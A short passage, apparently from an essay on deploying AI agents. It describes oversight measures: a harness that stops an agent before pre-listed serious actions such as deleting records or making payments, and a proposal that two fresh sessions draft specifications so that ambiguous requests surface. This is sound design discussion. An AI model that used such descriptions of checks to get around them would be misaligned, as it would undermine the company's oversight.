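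Decisions with serious consequences are easier to catch than decisions that rest on an ambiguous request. A company can list in advance the actions that always need its consent, such as deleting records, making payments or taking the application offline, and the harness can stop the agent before any of them. The company can't list ambiguities in advance, and an agent that has settled on one reading of a request may not notice another. The company could have two fresh sessions each write a specification from the same request, then answer questions only where the two differ. This would miss any misreading the sessions share, and nobody seems to have tested how common those are.
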